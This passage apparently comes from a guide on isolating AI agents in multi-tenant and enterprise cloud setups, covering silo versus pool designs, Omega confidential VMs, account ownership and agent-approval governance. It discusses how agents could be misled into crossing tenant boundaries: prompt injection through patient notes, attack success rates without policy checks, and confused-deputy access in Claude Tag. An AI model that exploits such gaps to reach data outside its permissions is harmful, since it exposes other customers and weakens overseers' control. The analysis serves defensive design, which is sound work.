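Companies that sell agents to many customers face a larger version of this choice, because $d$ can grow with every sale. AWS's *Agent deployment models* describes two basic designs. In a silo, each customer gets dedicated agents and resources. In a pool, all customers share them, so the system has to work out whose data each request may access. AWS calls a mix of the two a hybrid or a bridge. For example, a provider might put two hospitals with strict compliance rules in silos and its other customers in a pool.

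A provider can also decide how far to separate customers in each part of the system. AWS News' *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) summarises AWS's advice on ten components. For document search, the options include a dedicated database for each customer and a shared one that filters documents by customer.

#### Axonius

Axonius sells software that keeps track of a company's computers and security gaps. An attacker would find that inventory useful, so mixing up two customers' data could do real damage. HKU SPACE's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an article by AWS and Axonius staff, explains how the company compared three designs:

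- In the pool, one deployed agent would serve everyone, and its code would read the customer's identity from a login token. New customers could start immediately, but keeping them apart would depend entirely on that code.
- In the bridge, customers would still share the agent, but a gateway would check every tool call against the customer's identity. A bug in the agent's code then wouldn't be enough to reach another customer's tools. This design had the most parts to set up.
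- In the silo, each customer would get a dedicated agent with its own access policy. Axonius would have to create, monitor and update hundreds of them.

Axonius chose the silo, and each agent connects to its own customer's private network. Axonius already had a private network for each of its hundreds of customers, so it had taken on much of the fixed cost before it added agents. An extra agent is also cheap to keep because AgentCore has no minimum fee. AWS allows 1,000 agents per account by default and can raise that limit.

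Axonius's customers still share a document store, which separates their data by filtering on labels. The article's own example of a bridge is a dedicated agent with a shared document store, so Axonius's "silo" looks more like a bridge. The store seems to hold mainly product manuals, in which case a faulty filter would expose little.

The article describes separate networks and agents for each customer but doesn't mention separate accounts, so several customers' agents may share one. If they do, a wildcard permission in one agent's role could still give it access to another customer's agent.

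Axonius also shares one set of AWS service endpoints across its customers' networks. Otherwise, each network would need its own endpoint for every service. Assuming 300 customers and five services, that would be 1,500 endpoints instead of five. At AWS's starting price of $0.01 an hour per endpoint, they would cost $10,950 a month in one zone instead of $36.50, though the service that shares the endpoints has its own charges.

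Model calls make up most of the cost of running Axonius's agents, so the company counts the tokens (the units of text that models process) each customer uses. If a customer exceeds its budget, an automatic policy blocks further calls, which limits the damage from a runaway agent. The dedicated agents make it easy to tell which customer's budget to charge.

According to HKU SPACE's repost, development took 10 days instead of an estimated eight weeks, a 75% reduction if both figures mean working days. This compares using AgentCore with building the infrastructure from scratch. A pool on AgentCore would have avoided much of the same work, so the reduction isn't evidence for silos over pools.

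#### A pool of clinics

AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* takes the opposite approach in a sample system for healthcare. Small clinics share one agent in a basic tier, and hospitals and larger centres share another in a premium tier with a stronger model. Each user's login token names the user's tier and clinic. From there, several checks keep the clinics apart:

1. AgentCore verifies the token before the agent's code runs, and each session gets its own microVM.
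2. To open its memory, the agent requests temporary credentials labelled with the tier, clinic and user.
3. When the agent looks up a patient, the tool obtains credentials that open only one clinic's rows in the database.
4. When the agent searches documents, a filter leaves out those with another clinic's label.

The database check in this design is much stronger than a filter in the agent's code, but the checks still depend on someone supplying the right clinic. The role behind the memory credentials requires all three labels, but AWS shows no check that they match the user's login, so code running as the agent could request another clinic's label. The example has no tool for running code, so a hidden instruction in a patient's notes probably couldn't cause this, but an ordinary programming error could.

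The tool gateway has a similar weakness. AWS says the gateway verifies the user's token, but the sample code sets it up to check the agent's role instead, and every clinic in a tier shares that role. Another rule lets basic-tier agents look up patients only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., but the agent supplies the time that the gateway checks. A developer who copies the sample should fix both problems.

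The equivalent mistakes would do less harm in a silo like Axonius's, because an agent that requested the wrong customer's data would be using a role and a network that are supposed to reach only one customer. In return, the clinics' provider can grow at lower cost. It can add a clinic without deploying another agent, and a fix to one agent reaches every clinic in the tier. Billing is less exact, because AWS separates model costs by tier and the provider has to estimate each clinic's share from logged token counts.

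#### When a pool becomes cheaper

Let $K$ be the extra monthly cost of building and maintaining a pool's checks, beyond what the automation for a silo would cost. If a silo adds a fixed cost $F$ for each customer and a pool adds almost none, the pool is cheaper once the number of customers exceeds

$$d^* = \frac{K}{F}.$$

Suppose $K$ is $5,000. If gateways and monitoring cost $46.50 per domain, as they do for the retailer, a pool becomes cheaper at 108 customers. At ProGlove's $1, the figure is 5,000. Labour that grows with each customer would lower both numbers. For a small provider whose pool needs only a few simple checks, $K$ could be zero or negative, in which case a silo would never save money. The formula leaves out the cost of exposing one customer's data to another, which for Axonius would probably matter more than the cost of the gateways.

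### Several trust domains in one machine

Separate machines are an expensive way to isolate agents if each one has to stay on. Omega, the platform from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (December 2025), avoids this by putting many agents in one confidential virtual machine. It uses three of the processor's privilege levels:

1. At the highest level, a small monitor checks the software as it starts and controls what the other levels can access.
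2. At the middle level, a platform starts the agents, stores their data and enforces the rules on what they may do.
3. At the lowest level, the agents run, each with its own memory.

The hardware protects the upper levels from the agents. There aren't enough levels to give each agent its own, so the platform separates the agents by controlling which parts of memory each can use. An agent also has no direct access to the network or disk. When it tries to call a tool or another agent, the platform checks the request against a written policy that the agent can't change.

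Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, while a separate confidential machine took about 18 seconds to start. Omega also used roughly a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed, and messages between agents arrived three to seven times as fast. Each turn of an agent's work took 5–20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers, which ran without the protection for data on the graphics processor.

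But the researchers took these measurements with the privilege levels switched off, because their prototype didn't yet support them. They timed a switch between levels, counted how many switches an agent would need, and estimated that switching would take at most 0.03% of the total time. That estimate is plausible for the switching itself, but nobody had yet shown the complete system running at that speed.

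Between 90% and 100% of simulated attacks on an agent using the model GPT OSS 120B succeeded without policy checks, and none succeeded with them, though in one of the five scenarios the defence relied on a user refusing to confirm the action. Checking a request took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's answer. The checks only partly restored the agent's usefulness under attack. It made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% under attack without them and 81% under attack with them.

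Omega could replace separate machines in some deployments, including those where the customer doesn't trust the cloud operator with access to the agents' memory. That would reduce the idle-server part of $F$. Crossings would be faster, but somebody would still have to write and maintain a policy for each one, so $b$ might hardly change.

Omega is a much weaker substitute for separate accounts. The agents would share a platform built on Linux, and a serious flaw in that platform could expose all of them. The design doesn't defend against denial-of-service attacks or against side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing. The retailer's payment function, ledger and backups would still be in a cloud account, along with other software that Omega doesn't control. If Omega's policy mistakenly let the support agent call the payment function, a separate finance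 account could still refuse the call.

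## Who owns the accounts and who approves an agent

Most of the cost of a separate account is labour, so the retailer has to decide who will create each account, choose who can log in, approve new agents and switch off any that misbehave. It could give these jobs to a central technology team, to the departments that use the agents, or to both.

### Three ways to own the accounts

If a central team owns every account, it builds and runs agents at the departments' request. This makes standards easier to enforce, but all departments wait in the same queue. According to *Generative AI operating models in enterprise organizations with Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, a central team that is too small can cancel out the benefits of central control.

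If each department owns its accounts, it can build and change agents without waiting for another team. It also keeps its own logs, so nobody can see what all the agents are doing unless the departments share their logs. Departments often still need central approval before an agent goes live, which uses up some of the time they saved.

AWS calls the third arrangement federated. Departments run their own agents, and a central team sets the rules on data, access and compliance. The central team can do this by supplying accounts with logging, network rules and organisation-wide limits already in place. The UK's Ministry of Justice supplies accounts in a similar way, though for ordinary applications. According to its *Creating accounts for end users*, a team proposes a change to shared configuration files, automated checks test it, and accepting the change creates the account.

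| Who owns the accounts | Who can act quickly | Who answers for a failure | Who sees the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central team | The central team, until its queue grows | The central team | The central team |
| Each department | The department | The department, though a failure between two departments may belong to nobody | Nobody, unless departments share their logs |
| Each department, in an account that the central team supplied | The department, within the limits | The department for its agents, and the central team for the limits | The central team, if it can read the logs |

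Suppose the finance agent pays a forged invoice. If the central team owns the account, it has to explain the payment but may not know which suppliers are genuine. If finance owns the account, its staff know the suppliers but may never have written a scoped role. In the third arrangement, finance is responsible for the invoice check, and the central team is responsible for any organisation-wide limit that failed.

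#### A company that changed its mind

Pictet Asset Management, an investment firm with more than 1,000 employees, started with central ownership and gave it up. ZenML's *Evolution from Centralized to Federated Generative AI Governance* (2025) summarises a talk Pictet gave with AWS. Pictet ran its language-model projects from one AWS account and routed every model call through a program that logged the team, model and prompt. The central team reviewed each project's code before release to make sure it used the program.

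This worked for two trial projects. As more arrived, they competed for the account's quotas, and the central team ended up with access to every project and more requests than it could handle. Pictet also struggled to divide the bill because it couldn't label individual model calls by team. Then several teams wanted to connect the central account to documents in their own accounts. Each connection needed cross-account roles, and it became unclear who was responsible for them.

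Pictet decided to let each team run its own AI services in its own account. The central team kept read-only access for monitoring and took on training, standard safeguards and help for new teams. When Pictet gave the talk, it was still making the change and didn't know whether the new arrangement would last. Most of its projects were tools for translation, research and sales, which had less freedom to act than a payment agent.

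The billing problem alone wouldn't justify the move because, according to HKU SPACE's repost, a company can label model calls by department within one account. The quotas and the central team's broad access are better reasons.

However, AWS's *Focus area 3* recommends one shared agent platform that departments use as a service instead of each building their own. For example, subsidiaries could share a compliance agent that applies each one's local rules. This is the pool from the previous section, with departments in place of customers, and it saves money in the same way. But a central team has to run it, and Pictet's central team couldn't keep up.

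### Which agents need central approval

In AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*, AWS proposes a central council that sets standards, with a governance lead in each business unit. It then sorts agents into those that a unit can deploy itself and those that the council must review:

| | The unit can deploy it | The council must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stays within one unit | Crosses units or involves shared systems |
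| A failure affects | Only the owning team | Other units or people outside the company |
| Regulation | Internal operations only | Export controls, safety certification or customer-facing rules |
| Human oversight | People can monitor it and step in | A person approves consequential actions |

Under AWS's rule, an agent needs central governance if it can change data outside its own unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or an outsider. Agents that a unit deploys itself still need an entry in a central register, a documented owner and measurable usage.

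The support agent clearly needs review because it deals with customers. A wrong payment affects a supplier, so the council also has to review the finance agent, and a person should approve large payments. The finance agent could be mistaken for an internal tool because only finance staff use it and it works with their department's own records.

AWS also sorts agents into four tiers. The top tier is for safety-critical or customer-facing agents, while the third is for agents internal to one unit, which get only periodic central review. A finance manager could reasonably choose the third tier for the finance agent, which could then get too little review. The retailer should therefore apply the rule about outsiders before assigning a tier.

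Only one of the retailer's six agents, the forecast agent, could go live without the council's approval. The returns and delivery agents deal with customers, and the personnel agent's mistakes could affect employees in every department. Even the forecast agent is exempt only if its role can't reach the payment system, because the rule depends on what an agent *can* change. In a shared account with wildcard permissions, all six would need review. Narrow roles and separate accounts therefore also reduce the number of agents that need approval.

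The refund path also needs review because it connects two departments. Otherwise, customer service and finance could each approve their own half without anyone checking what a stranger could do with the two combined.

Microsoft's IT department uses more gradual approval for agents that its employees build. In slides from April 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists four levels:

- Green: the agent gets automatic approval.
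- Yellow: the agent goes live while reviewers look at it.
- Amber: the agent goes live only after approval.
- Red: the agent needs a high-risk exception.

The level of review depends partly on the agent's data, its permissions and whether it can write as well as read. According to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, simple agents that only retrieve information need no review, because their access is tied to their creator's. A custom agent needs security, privacy, accessibility and responsible-AI reviews before it can enter the company's catalogue.

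Yellow, which lets an agent run before its review is finished, is a sensible compromise for an agent that summarises meeting notes. It would be a bad choice for the finance agent, which could send money before anyone finished the review.

AWS expects central control to loosen as units gain experience. Its suggested signs of readiness include two quarters without a critical incident and a registration rate above 90%. If a unit has $R$ registered agents and finds $U$ unregistered ones, its measured rate is

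$$\frac{R}{R+U}.$$

A unit that never looks for unregistered agents will therefore score 100%. Someone outside the unit should look for them, perhaps by comparing the register with each account's bill.

### Grouping accounts by the controls they need

As AWS suggests, the retailer sorted its accounts into folders by function and shared controls, not by department. Google and Microsoft give similar advice for their clouds. Microsoft says groups should be used to assign policies, and warns against deeply nested groups that copy a company's structure.

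Folders named after departments can cause problems when a company reorganises. Suppose the retailer had named its folders this way, and finance became part of operations. If an administrator moved the finance account to the operations folder, the account would lose the finance folder's limits and take on those of the operations folder, even though the payment agent's job hadn't changed. In a folder for accounts that make payments, the account would keep its limits whoever managed it.

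AWS similarly recommends building accounts around software services instead of teams, because giving a new team access to an account is much easier than moving a service to another account.

The retailer's grouping makes this harder to follow. Its returns, support and delivery agents share the customer-service account, which saves money until one of them changes owner. If the warehouse takes over returns, its staff will need to manage the returns agent. The company could give them access to the shared account, where they might also be able to change the other two agents. Or it could move the returns agent to another account and rebuild its role, stores and path to the order records.

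The advice has exceptions. AWS also calls the way a company operates, which may well be by business unit, a primary consideration in organising its accounts. Google Cloud recommends grouping by subsidiary when subsidiaries operate independently under different regulations, and by product when one team controls a product's whole lifecycle. In those cases the reporting lines happen to match real differences in policy. For most companies, ownership is a good reason to give a workload its own account, but it doesn't reliably show which limits the account needs.

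### How ownership goes wrong

#### New accounts take too long

HashiCorp's *How Toyota scaled cloud onboarding with HCP Terraform and AFT* reports that a new AWS account at Toyota used to take up to two months. A new account at the software company Autodesk took up to two weeks and about $500 of employees' time, according to AWS. A team with a finished agent and access to an existing account is unlikely to wait that long for a new one.

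Waiting can also cost more than the separation. If an agent saves $1,000 a week, an eight-week delay costs $8,000, enough to cover the fixed cost of another domain in the earlier example for almost two years. So a manager who puts the agent in an existing account may be making a reasonable choice for the department, even though it exposes everyone else in that account.

Stricter rules could make this worse. AWS warns that slow central approval leads teams to build agents without permission, and says the central team should aim mainly to make the approved route faster than the workaround. Automating account creation can help a lot. Toyota now usually creates an account in two business days, and Autodesk in about ten minutes. Both figures come from vendors of the tools involved, but creating an account is repetitive work that scripts do well. Deciding whether an agent should have payment rights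 will still take time.

#### Accounts outlive their owners

According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, projects belong to the organisation and stay active when the employee who created them leaves. This is useful for a payment system, which shouldn't stop because somebody resigned. But it also means an agent can keep running with nobody reading its alerts or reviewing its role.

Under Microsoft's general policy, each agent must have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and agents without an owner are deleted. Microsoft doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents. Personal agents are removed when their owner leaves, while teams have to keep confirming that they are still responsible for theirs. Some of the automation was still being planned in April 2026.

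AWS recommends moving former employees' accounts to a "suspended" folder whose policy denies every action. The retailer should first check what else is in the account. If the departed employee was the only named owner of the finance account, suspending it would stop supplier payments and refunds as well as the agent.

#### One group administers everything

Separate accounts restrict the agents, but not an engineer who can log in to every account. If the same five people administer all the accounts, a thief who steals one of their logins can get into all of them. A coding agent running under one of those logins could do as much damage if somebody gave it a prompt like the one in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise.

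The management account is the most sensitive because its administrators have privileged access to the whole organisation, according to AWS's *Design principles for your multi-account strategy*. AWS also recommends an emergency role in every account, which a few users in the management account can assume if normal logins fail. These roles have to bypass ordinary limits to be useful, so they are a permanent way into every account. To protect these roles, AWS suggests giving one person the password and another the hardware security key, and sending an alert whenever anyone uses the role.

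Day-to-day work needs less access. The retailer could give the central team read-only access, as Pictet did, and let finance administer its own account. Microsoft places administrators of identity, data protection and threat detection in its security organisation, and those who publish agents in another. The division isn't complete, because Microsoft still has a global administrator role.

#### Nobody owns the crossings

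AWS describes a case in which one unit's agent writes to a shared system and another unit's agent acts on outdated data from it, while neither team knows the other exists. Each agent may be working exactly as its owner intended. AWS's framework gives every agent an owner and has the council coordinate incidents that cross units, but it doesn't give the path between two agents an owner.

The refund path could easily end up this way. Customer service maintains the form and finance maintains the function, but somebody also has to decide whether $100 is still the right limit and run the tests after either one changes. Finance is the better choice for both jobs because it would lose the money. The retailer could list the path in its register as it would an agent, with a finance employee as its owner and a contact in customer service.

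### How companies divide their own agents

Few companies have written publicly about how they divide their own agents. The two most detailed reports, from Microsoft and Anthropic, are mainly about workplace tools, and neither describes giving each trust domain its own cloud account. Both companies sell the products they describe.

Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents and is using a central register to find out who owns them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft puts Agent 365 to work* (2026). On Power Platform, its low-code system for building apps and agents, Microsoft is moving away from widely shared environments. Each environment must belong to a person or a team. Employees get a personal one for small projects and must request one for business use, which brings further reviews. Microsoft then groups the environments by type, sensitivity and similar properties, and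 applies rules based on each group's risk. This is much the same as grouping accounts by shared controls. Microsoft also acknowledges "partial blind spots" in monitoring in its slides.

Anthropic uses fewer, larger divisions. Its *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes "a handful of security boundaries" for the whole company, each covering entire Slack workspaces and document libraries. People and agents share information freely inside a boundary, though each agent has its own credentials and tools. Anthropic says that deciding access one document at a time confused both people and agents, and that agents do better work with more context. Anthropic gives examples but no measurements of how much the wider access helped or what it exposed.

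Claude Tag puts Claude in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and one identity across a workspace's public channels. Administrators decide what each identity can access. An employee who can't open a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it if the channel's identity has access. This makes Claude a confused deputy by design, under the definition given earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that this access model is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

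Administrators can avoid this by giving the channel no more access than its least privileged member. If $C$ is what Claude can reach in a channel and $U_i$ is what member $i$ can reach, the condition is

$$C \subseteq \bigcap_i U_i.$$

AWS gives the same rule for code interpreters, and it has the same drawback. If one trainee joins the finance channel, Claude loses access to everything the trainee can't see. Anthropic plans an optional check on the person asking, which would limit each request from member $i$ to $C \cap U_i$. The trainee's requests would then stay within the trainee's permissions, while the finance manager could still use Claude to read the ledger.
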